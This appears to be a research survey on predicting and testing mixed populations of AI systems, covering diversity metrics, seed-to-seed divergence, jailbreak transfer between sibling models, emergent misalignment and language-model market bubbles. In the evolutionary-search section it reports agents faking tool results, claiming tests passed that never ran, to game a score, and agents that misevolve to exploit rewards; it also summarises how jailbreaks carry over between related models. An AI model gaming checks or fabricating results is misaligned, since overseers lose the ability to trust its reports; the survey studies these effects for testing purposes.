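# Predictability and testing of heterogeneous populations of AI systems

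## What is a heterogeneous population of AI systems, and how is its diversity measured?

A population of AI systems is a set of systems that act in or on the same environment, such as the trading programs on one exchange or the coding agents in one repository. The population is heterogeneous if its members behave differently in the same situation, and homogeneous if they behave alike. Heterogeneous populations often have no designer. Several companies release AI agents (programs that take actions for a user as well as answering questions), the agents operate in the same market or network, and customers' choices determine the mixture. Research on such mixtures comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning (in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment), swarm robotics, software reliability and, more recently, experiments with language models.

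Shopping agents make a convenient example. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows, gave three models the same generic request to choose a good one, and shuffled the positions from trial to trial. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 25% of the time. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right-hand side. (These are models of 2025, and newer ones may have other habits.)

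Suppose a thousand shoppers send such agents into one marketplace. The composition of this population is the list of systems in it, with the number of each. The Fitbit's market share is a collective behaviour, meaning an outcome of the whole population rather than of any one agent. The share is about 35% if half the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4 and 41% if four fifths do, even though each system behaves the same way in both cases. These figures are weighted averages, which work only because each agent in the experiment shopped alone. A weighted average may not be enough once a product can sell out or a seller can react to what the agents buy. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a test environment for such interactions, in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents and the two sides may have quite different architectures.

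A variant shares an ancestor with another member of the population but differs from it by a later change. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and market share shifted substantially between products. A provider's update can therefore suddenly change a population's composition without any action by shoppers.

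### Differences in construction and differences in behaviour

The most obvious source of difference is the base model, the large network that a vendor trains and others build on. Two systems with the same design and data can still differ in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, also produces variants, as does changing the prompt or persona. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), all the agents run on one frozen language model and differ only in the standing instructions that tell each one when to act and how. Agents can also differ in their tools and memory. An agent that can look up last month's prices has options that an otherwise identical agent lacks. Evolutionary search produces variants by copying systems, altering the copies and keeping those that score best.

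These are all differences in construction, which need not produce differences in behaviour, so counting them does not measure how diversely the systems behave. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) trained four simulated robots, each with its own neural network, to steer towards goals on a plane. The behavioural distance between any two robots was around 1.4 when each had its own goal, but only 0.07 or 0.08 when all four had the same goal, even though the networks shared no parameters. Changes to prompts also vary in how much they affect behaviour. When Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to ignore a product's position, the position bias barely weakened, but adding an instruction to put price first made the agents much more sensitive to price.

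Real collections of models may be less diverse than their size suggests. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) studied pools of models used with a router, a program that assigns each query to one model. Fewer than ten well-chosen models captured most of the behavioural diversity in one large pool, and four were enough in another. Artificial groups of purpose-designed specialists were considerably more diverse than equally large groups of real models.

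Systems built the same way can also behave differently. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) measures diversity among robots that all run one shared network. The robots differ only in a short list of numbers describing what each can physically do. The network receives this list along with the observation, and its output can change with it. Whether the robots count as one construction or several depends on whether the list is treated as part of the robot or part of the situation. If it is part of the robot, two robots can respond differently to the same situation; otherwise, they are one system facing two situations. Prompts raise the same ambiguity. Huot and colleagues count the model, prompt, tools and role together as one actor, which is sensible if one cares what a deployed agent will do. Even agents that match in all four can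 act differently if they choose actions partly at random.

### Four objects of prediction

Whether such a population is predictable depends on what one wants to forecast, and at least four things are on offer.

One prediction target is a member's next action, such as whether an agent will buy the Fitbit when shown a given page. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasts about single inputs, sets a slightly coarser task, in which a second model, the assessor, reads the prompt and estimates the probability that the first model's answer will be valid.

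Another prediction target is the behaviour of a member that nobody has tested yet, such as an agent that a vendor has only announced. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) attempts this for success rates. It leaves one model out of a set of 100, builds a predictor from the others, and forecasts the missing model's success rate without running it.

Another possible target of prediction is the outcome of one run, meaning one execution of an experiment, market or match from start to finish. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a research field, gives the example of predicting which team of AI agents will win the next match in an online video game, given the line-ups.

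The distribution of outcomes over many runs is often easier to predict than the outcome of a single run. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) put language-model agents into simulated markets for 300 periods, with two to six seeds for each pairing of competitors. The seed controlled the market and the conventional pricing algorithms but not the language model's sampling, and some markets that differed only in seed diverged substantially. The large gaps between opponent types nevertheless persisted across seeds. The study therefore treats its results as a ranking of opponent types and draws no conclusion from differences of a few hundredths, which seems about right for so few runs.

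A forecaster can know the distribution of outcomes exactly and still be unable to predict a single outcome well. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast for one toss is 0.7, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. More computing power cannot reduce this error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor can reach, within a stated family of predictors and a stated budget. Part of that error comes from chance, as with the coin, and part from the weakness of the predictors. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One fails on winding roads, so a formula with a single variable predicts its failures well, while two others fail in patterns that no simple formula captures.

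### Controllability

Controllability, a separate property, is how reliably a developer can specify, bound, correct and stop what systems do. The technical specification TS 8200, from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024), defines it more narrowly as the property that lets a controller (a human or another external agent) intervene in a system's functioning. Under this definition, the system must present its state to the controller and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that is unsafe because it can no longer accept and carry out instructions is in what ISO/IEC call an "out of control state".

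A system can be easy to stop but practically impossible to predict, like a slot machine with a working off switch. The two properties are still related, because a supervisor who cannot anticipate trouble will often press the switch too late. A definition for one system doesn't fully cover a population. In the imaginary marketplace, for example, each vendor can halt its own agents, but no vendor can halt the market share that all of them jointly produce.

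### System Neural Diversity, step by step

Behavioural diversity is how much the members of a population differ in their actions when given the same observation. Bettini and colleagues reduce it to a single number, System Neural Diversity (SND), in three steps.

The first step takes one observation and two members. Each member has a policy, a rule that maps an observation to a probability distribution over actions, and the method compares the two distributions with the 2-Wasserstein distance, $W_2$. If one pictures each distribution as a heap of sand, this distance reflects the least costly way to reshape one heap into the other. For normal (bell-shaped) distributions whose action dimensions are independent, it has a simple form, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$:

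$$W_2=\sqrt{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_i-\sigma_j\rVert^2}$$

If both members act deterministically, the $W_2$ distance between their policies is the distance between their actions. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence works poorly here because it grows towards infinity as two policies with different means become nearly deterministic, while $W_2$ approaches the distance between the means.

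The second step averages over observations. The researchers let the team run, collect a set $B$ of moments from those runs, and feed what each of the $n$ members observed at each moment to both members of the pair:

$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|B|\,n}\sum_{o^t\in B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}W_2\big(\pi_i(o^t_k),\pi_j(o^t_k)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of member $i$, and $o^t_k$ is what member $k$ observed at time $t$. The third step averages over all pairs of members:

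$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}d(i,j)$$

For example, three deterministic pricing agents, A, B and C, each observe a rival's price and respond with a change to their own, in euros. The sample contains only two observations to keep the arithmetic short.

| Observation | A | B | C | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival cuts its price | −4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
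| The rival holds its price | 0 | +1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average distance | | | | 1 | 3 | 2 |

SND is the mean of the bottom row, (1 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2 euros. SND has no upper limit, and a value of 2 for prices cannot be compared with a value of 2 for robot speeds. It also counts differences in randomness, so two agents that both leave the price unchanged on average, but with standard deviations of 1 and 3 euros, are 2 euros apart.

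Bettini and colleagues prove two properties. If every pair of members is at the same distance, adding another member at that distance leaves SND unchanged. In their navigation task, with a separate goal for each robot, the value stayed between 1.42 and 1.51 as the team grew from two robots to eight. The second property concerns redundancy. When $n$ members split equally into $n_c$ groups, identical within a group and at distance $x$ across groups,

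$$\mathrm{SND}=x\,\frac{n(n_c-1)}{n_c(n-1)}$$

which falls as the groups fill up. With two goals, the measured value went from 1.49 for two robots to 0.81 for eight; the formula gives 0.85.

Adding a duplicate can also raise SND, because SND depends on how many members share each behaviour as well as on which behaviours are present. For example, three identical members and one outlier at distance 1 from them have an SND of 0.5, and adding a second copy of the outlier raises it to 0.6.

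### What the number leaves out

Huot and colleagues point out that an average over pairs discards the pattern of the distances. For example, SND is 2 for two pairs of identical agents with a distance of 3 between the pairs. It is also 2 for four agents that are all 2 apart, although the first population contains two behaviours and the second contains four. Huot and colleagues adapt an older measure, Hierarchic Social Entropy, which groups members at every distance threshold $h$, computes the Shannon entropy of the groups (a measure of how many there are and how evenly they divide the members), and adds up the results over all thresholds. It gives 3 for the first population and 4 for the second. It also grows with every new behaviour, from 1.51 to 5.21 in the experiment where SND stayed flat. Neither number replaces the full table of distances, which is easy to publish next to them.

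Rare behaviour is the more serious gap for safety. Suppose two purchasing agents agree on everything except one kind of message, which appears once in 10,000 observations. When it appears, one agent pays out 1,000 euros and the other pays nothing. A sample of 1,000 independent observations will miss the message about 90% of the time, and the measured distance will then be exactly zero. Even a perfectly representative sample would give a distance of only 10 cents. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) point out that, for a closely related measure, a distance of zero shows only that two policies match on the observations that actually occur. Bettini and colleagues deliberately sample from ordinary runs, because a policy may act arbitrarily on inputs it never met in training. This is reasonable for studying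 a team at its task but a poor way to look for hidden faults, and a new composition may lead the members into situations that the old runs never reached.

Measuring diversity at each moment can miss differences that appear over time. If every robot in a team searches until an alarm sounds and then every robot flees, SND is zero because the members match at each moment, even though the team has two very different behaviours. Büchi and colleagues therefore propose Neural Manifold Diversity, which compares the behaviours in use across many parallel runs, regardless of which member uses them. A small difference now may also grow into a large one later. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) addresses this with a measure that adds discounted future differences to the present one and uses a language-inference model to judge whether two actions are equivalent.

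SND also requires all members to share one set of possible observations and one set of possible actions (*Graph-SND*, 2026). Shopping agents with different tools don't meet that condition, and vendors rarely release the full action distributions that SND needs. Huot and colleagues instead score each system on a fixed list of prompts and compare the lists of scores, but two systems that fail the same prompt in opposite ways look identical on it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter method in a four-player game of seven rounds, where each player can only cooperate or not. It tests every strategy against every possible history of its opponents' moves, 30 times each. The resulting fingerprint has 5,461 entries and covers every situation in the game, but very few deployed systems could be tested this exhaustively.

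## Why do systems built in the same way behave differently?

Training a model twice on the same data with different random seeds usually produces two models that score about the same but behave differently on some inputs. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. It can affect which rule the network learns because the data are often consistent with several rules.

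Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent on old invoices. In these records, every genuine invoice had a known supplier and a valid order number, and every fraudulent one had neither. An agent that checks only the supplier and an agent that checks only the order number will both score 100% on these records and on any others like them. They will first differ when a known supplier sends an invoice with an invalid order number, and the company may already be using one of them to make payments by then.

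### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model) underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same expected error. For a model $f$, this expected error, or risk, is

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

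where $P$ is the distribution that the training data come from and $\ell$ measures how wrong the answer $f(X)$ is when the right answer is $Y$. Developers normally choose and check models by estimating this one number. If several models come close to the lowest possible value, the number gives no reason to prefer any of them, and the seed decides. A larger test set drawn from $P$ doesn't help, because $P$ contains no invoices on which the two purchasing agents disagree.

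Models can also fail because the training data favor the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. Training on such pictures favors using the ink in every copy, so a tester who finds the fault in one copy can expect it in the rest. The tester can't expect this when the pipeline is underspecified, because one copy may have a fault that another lacks.

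### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of the network. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

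The researchers then ran the copies on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of HANS's six broad categories. Nearly all the divergence came from the sixth, in which sentences share words but not meaning, and the standard scores gave no sign beforehand that the copies would differ there.

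The copies seem to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work on their loss landscape, the surface that gives the training error for every possible setting of the weights. Copies that used syntax lay in one basin of this surface, and copies that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words lay in another. Sorting the 100 copies by basin produced essentially the same groups as sorting them by score on the hard category.

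D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in several other fields. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. They also built 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are, by pretraining BERT five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. Test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The models also associated occupations with a gender, and the correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models.

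Some differences between models trained with different seeds are only noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. Most of the apparent variation therefore came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality between runs. A gap of 1 point between models that differ only in seed may be test noise, but test noise is very unlikely to explain a range from 0% to 66%.

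### Safety behaviour across seeds and fine-tunes

Language models add another kind of noise, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switched between refusing and complying with the same request across samples. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and the mean rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and still 7.8% at temperature 0. Anyone who compares two variants using one answer per prompt will mistake some of this noise for a difference between them.

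Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how the training seed affects a model's safety. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless question-and-answer data, with five seeds per setting and a saved checkpoint after each pass through the data. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. The results varied most for the Llama model after four passes, where copies trained with different seeds fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests. Some of this gap comes from randomness in sampling, and copies trained the same way are typically closer than these extremes from the most variable setting. Even so, two laboratories that ran the same recipe once each could publish noticeably different safety scores.

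The most thorough test so far separates the stages of training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models of 1 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal) 20 times. The researchers then correlated the prompts' success rates between models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, they divided the raw correlation $r$ by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistently each model's results repeat. This estimates what the correlation would be without measurement noise, which is 1 for two models that fail on exactly the same prompts.

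Models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984, even though the order of their safety training differed. Models from different runs on the same data correlated at only 0.811, slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on different data. The data mattered surprisingly little here, and so did the seed. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its own seed, with identical starting weights and data order, the new models correlated at just 0.844 with the old ones and with each other. Graphics processors do not always do arithmetic in the same order, and the tiny differences this causes apparently grow over a long training run. A developer who keeps the seed and the data, but not the trained weights, therefore cannot count on reproducing the same model.

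This appears to conflict with the BERT result, where copies of a single pretrained model diverged widely. One likely reason for the difference is that the safety training in the jailbreak experiment included many jailbreaks, and so contained a good deal of information about the tested behaviour, whereas BERT's fine-tuning data contained very little about sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Another possible reason is that Chang's models kept their whole network from pretraining, while each BERT copy received a freshly initialised classifier. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The jailbreak models are also very small by current standards and all come from one family. The automatic judge missed many refusals, though the gap between same-run and different-run pairs reappeared when people labelled the answers of four models.

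Variants of a model fine-tuned on different data can differ in ways that a single score doesn't capture. Narrow fine-tuning sometimes causes emergent misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training task. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared variants fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material and found misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively. The medical and sports variants had nearly the same rate, but that doesn't show that they misbehave in the same ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles.

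### A changed variant, a changed collective

Differences between related models can carry over to the populations they form. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had 625 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, each with about four neighbours. In every round, an agent saw its neighbours' last moves and earnings, then chose one move to play against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 units each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors also earned nothing. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

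The researchers filled the grid with copies of one model at a time, and cooperation settled into markedly different patterns across the nine models they tested. Two of these were "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which third parties had edited to suppress refusals. Both produced systematically different cooperation over time from the originals, although nobody had edited them for this game. Two pairs of models in a single game are thin evidence, and the larger edited model also came in its own compressed format, so the edit may not be the only difference. Neither randomly varying the temperature from agent to agent nor assigning the agents different personas changed the results much.

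The study's main purpose was to compare the agents with people who had played the same game. The Llama 4 population came closest to the human one, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. Its individual agents were much less like people. On the grid, the share of rounds in which a player cooperated varied less among agents than among humans, with standard deviations of 0.069 and 0.170. Agents that had just defected also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from human players. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved the match in some respects, but the decision rules still differed from those of humans. Underspecification therefore has a counterpart at the level of populations, since quite different individual rules can produce much the same collective curve. A familiar curve is thus weak evidence that the individual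 members behave in familiar ways.

### Evolutionary search and its inherited quirks

Random seeds cause variation incidentally, whereas evolutionary search is designed to produce it. The search makes altered copies of existing systems (mutation) and favors those that score best (selection). A descendant starts with everything its ancestor had, including quirks that the score does not measure. Selection works against such a quirk only if it lowers the score.

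*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolving programs and simulated organisms that subverted the researchers' intentions, exposed unnoticed bugs, or arrived at adaptations like those in nature. Researchers had long known of such surprises, but had mostly shared the stories only with each other. These anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but they do show that programs can score well in ways that the designer of the score never considered.

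*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to coding agents. It starts with one simple agent that runs on a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and can rewrite its own code. At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and builds it into a copy of itself. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, compared with 20% for the original.

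Two sibling agents from this archive had the same goal but behave differently. Both got a finer tool for editing files. One tool replaces a piece of text wherever it occurs in the file, while the other returns an error if the text occurs more than once. On a file with three matching lines, the first would normally change all three and the second would change none. Many later agents built on the second tool, so its stricter check spread through a large part of the family tree.

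An inherited design can also behave differently on a new base model. When Zhang and colleagues moved the original and evolved agents to o3-mini, the success rate was 23.0% with the original design and 33.0% with the evolved one. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The evolved design therefore reversed the ranking of the two models, since o3-mini had scored higher with the original design.

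An agent's score also doesn't reliably predict how well its descendants will do. Twice in the lineage of the best agent, a child did worse than its parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure computed over a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants.

Selection can favour a trick over a solution if both score equally well. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same search to stop agents from inventing tool results, such as claiming that tests had passed when no one had run them. Agents optimised the measured score without fixing the problem more often when they could see the code that checked for invented results, so the researchers hid that code. They still report an example of such a trick. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. All the agents ran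 in isolated environments, and the archive kept every change for later review.

Agents that keep changing after release can diverge even if no one intends it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and found weakened safety behaviour, exploitation of reward signals and reuse of insecure tools, even in agents built on leading models. The prompt-based remedies it tested only partly helped. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains how memory can cause such changes. An agent stores episodes that received good feedback and retrieves them in similar cases. If a purchasing agent is praised for approving invoices quickly in a busy week, it will draw on those approvals in later cases. An identical copy in a quieter office stores different episodes, so after a few months the two may treat the same invoice differently.

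### Family trees of public models

The Darwin Gödel Machine records the full ancestry of its agents, while public repositories hold less complete records for far more models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and reconstructed which models derive from which. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. Its 18 direct children were 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantisations (copies that store the weights with less precision to save memory). Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own.

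Traits change quickly as models are adapted from one another. A child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases, and its listed task differed in 23%. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings were more alike on average than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. With a change rate of 23%, a child keeps the parent's trait 77% of the time, but two siblings both keep it only 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% of the time. Developers who adapt the same model therefore seem to change it in similar ways. Derived models tend to support fewer languages, usually keeping English, and to move from restrictive licences to permissive ones.

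These similarities are in the models' descriptions, such as their licence, language and task labels, not in their behaviour. Two fine-tunes with identical labels may refuse different requests. The documentation also gets thinner with each generation. On average, a parent's description is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions marked as automatically generated. So buyers often have the least information about the models that are most generations removed from the one the original developer tested.

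### What a test of one variant tells about its siblings

A test result carries over to a sibling model to the extent that the two models share whatever caused it. The jailbreak experiment gives the clearest figures because Chang and colleagues varied one stage of training at a time. The middle column of the table shows what share of the prompts that succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model also did so on the other. The last column concerns the attack template (a reusable disguise for harmful requests) that worked best on the first model.

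| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Highly reliable prompts that carry over | Best template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

The correlations are high even in the bottom row, partly because all the models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest attacks. A serious weakness in one model is therefore a good reason to check every related model for it. A prompt's failure on one model is weaker evidence about the others, since a related model from another pretraining run may still comply. A defence built against the attack template that works best on the first model will also often target the wrong template for the second.

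The pretraining data had little influence on which prompts succeeded in making a model fail, but accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in how often prompts succeeded. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. All three estimates have wide margins of error. A single model is still only a rough guide to how models built the same way behave on average. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets of pretraining data using one model for each, they ranked the sets wrongly in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of six models per set. Testing more than one model built the same way reduces this error and is the only way to see how much such models differ.

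A parent model can provide some evidence of how its future variants will behave. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. This fits the finding that the medical, financial and sports fine-tunes all shifted towards the same misaligned answers by similar amounts. However, the medical variant had written those answers, which may have made the three look more alike than they are.

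All of this assumes that the tester knows which models are related, which is often unclear because documentation is sparse. The models' behaviour may show how they are related. Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time, using the success rates of only 50 random jailbreak prompts. However, they showed this only for models whose safety training differed in its random seed, and most related models in a public repository have been fine-tuned in quite different ways.

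## When does mixing different systems make the collective outcome harder to predict?

Testing each system in a population separately is not always enough to predict how the systems will behave together. Individual tests can be especially poor predictors when the systems all react to something they jointly produce, such as a market price, and when the mix of systems is close to a point where a small change can determine which outcome occurs.

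The clearest evidence comes from *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which ran a simulated asset market with 15 language models, first with copies of one model at a time and then with mixtures. For all but one of the models, markets made up only of its copies gave consistent outcomes. A market of six different models formed a price bubble in about half of 50 runs, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

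### A market in which forecasts set the price

The design follows a laboratory experiment with human participants that Cars Hommes and colleagues published in 2008. Six participants each advise a pension fund, and their only task is to forecast the price of one asset over 50 periods. A higher forecast leads the fund to buy more, which pushes the price up. The price in period $t$ is

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+r}\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6}p^e_{h,t+1}+\bar{y}\right)$$

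where $p^e_{h,t+1}$ is participant $h$'s forecast for the next period, $r$ is the interest rate on a safe bank account (5%) and $\bar{y}$ is the average dividend (3 guilders). In words, today's price is the average forecast of tomorrow's price plus the dividend, discounted by the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60. This is also the asset's fundamental value, the amount that its future dividends are worth today (3 / 0.05).

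Participants know the interest rate and the average dividend, so they can work out the fundamental value of 60. They don't know the price equation, the number of other participants or what the others forecast. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and a forecast that misses by 7 guilders or more earns nothing. The experiment caps forecasts at 1,000, but participants learn this only if they try to go higher. Saxena and colleagues count a run as a bubble if the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods.

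Suppose five participants forecast 60 and the sixth forecasts 1,000. The average forecast is 216.7, and the price is (216.7 + 3) / 1.05, or about 209. If two participants forecast 1,000, the average rises to 373.3 and the price to about 358, which is above the bubble threshold. Two of the six participants can therefore keep the price at bubble level by continuing to forecast 1,000.

Getting there is harder. If $k$ participants forecast some price $F$ and the rest stay at 60, the equation becomes

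$$p_t-60=\frac{k}{6.3}\,(F-60)$$

Suppose the price is 80, which is 20 above the fundamental value. If all six participants expect a rise, they only need to forecast a little over 81 to push the price higher. If only five expect a rise, they need to forecast just over 85, and if only two do, they need to forecast more than 123. A small group of trend-followers therefore has to extrapolate very aggressively to keep the price from falling back towards 60. Whether a bubble forms depends largely on how many participants follow the trend, and each one decides whether to follow it by looking at a price that the others helped to set.

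### Fifteen models alone, then six together

Four models (o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) formed a bubble in every run when grouped with copies of themselves. Ten others never did. Of those ten, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash forecast 60 or very nearly 60 throughout, while the other seven made biased forecasts but never started a full bubble. Only Qwen3-32B had mixed results, forming a bubble in 40% of its 15 runs. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment produced a bubble.

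Some of this consistency rests on few runs. Saxena and colleagues ran several of the models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, only six times each at the standard settings. A model that forms bubbles in a third of its runs would still have about a 9% chance of forming none in six. The evidence is firmer for the models with 15 to 20 runs.

Copies of the same model did not all make the same forecasts, except for Gemini-3-Flash. These differences did not change the broad outcome.

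For the mixed market, the researchers chose six models that had each been consistent alone. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles, R1-Llama and Gemma had made biased forecasts but no bubbles, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or near 60. The 50 mixed runs fell into five categories, though a forecaster who knew the earlier results might have expected the four models that had not formed bubbles to restrain the other two.

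| Outcome | Share of runs | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble, low volatility | 30% | Varied little in either half of the run, usually close to 60 |
| No bubble, some volatility | 18% | Moved around more, but never stayed above 300 for three periods |
| Bubble, early volatility | 30% | Swung widely in the first 25 periods only |
| Bubble, late volatility | 12% | Swung widely in the last 25 periods only |
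| Bubble, persistent volatility | 10% | Swung widely in both halves, often with several bubbles |

A bubble formed in 52% of the 50 runs, so predicting whether the next run will contain one is about as hard as predicting a fair coin toss. The expected squared error is about 0.25, compared with almost zero for a market of Qwen3-14B copies. With so few runs, the true bubble rate is also uncertain and could be anywhere from roughly 38% to 66%.

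High randomness in the models' answers doesn't seem to explain the result. The main experiment used a temperature of 1, but the market also formed bubbles in 55% of 20 runs at temperature 0.3 and 41% of 17 at 0.7. Some randomness remains even at 0.3, so the mixture probably amplifies small random differences between runs. Nobody can check this by replaying a run exactly, because Google's service, which ran two of the six models, does not let users reproduce results by fixing the seed.

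A market of identical agents can also be this unpredictable. Qwen3-14B can run with or without reasoning, the text it writes to itself before answering. Its copies formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of 40 with it off. Saxena and colleagues then left reasoning off but added a prompt that suggested fitting curves to the price trend. Bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs, the same rate as in the mixed market, although all six agents were copies with the same prompt. A plausible explanation is that any change that brings a market close to its tipping point can make it unpredictable, including mixing models that tend to form bubbles with models that don't.

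### Members that adapt to one another

The calm models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, cannot both have kept to their usual forecasts of 60 in the mixed market. With those two at 60 and the other four participants at the cap, the price equation gives a maximum of about 657, and actual prices went well above that.

To study this adaptation, Saxena and colleagues set up markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one agent of another kind. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini each started by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. They had good reason to switch, since an agent that forecasts 60 while the price is above 67 earns nothing. Their written explanations suggest that GPT-5 Mini moved gradually from relying on fundamental value to following the trend, while Gemini-3-Flash tried to work out how the other participants were forecasting and predicted their next move.

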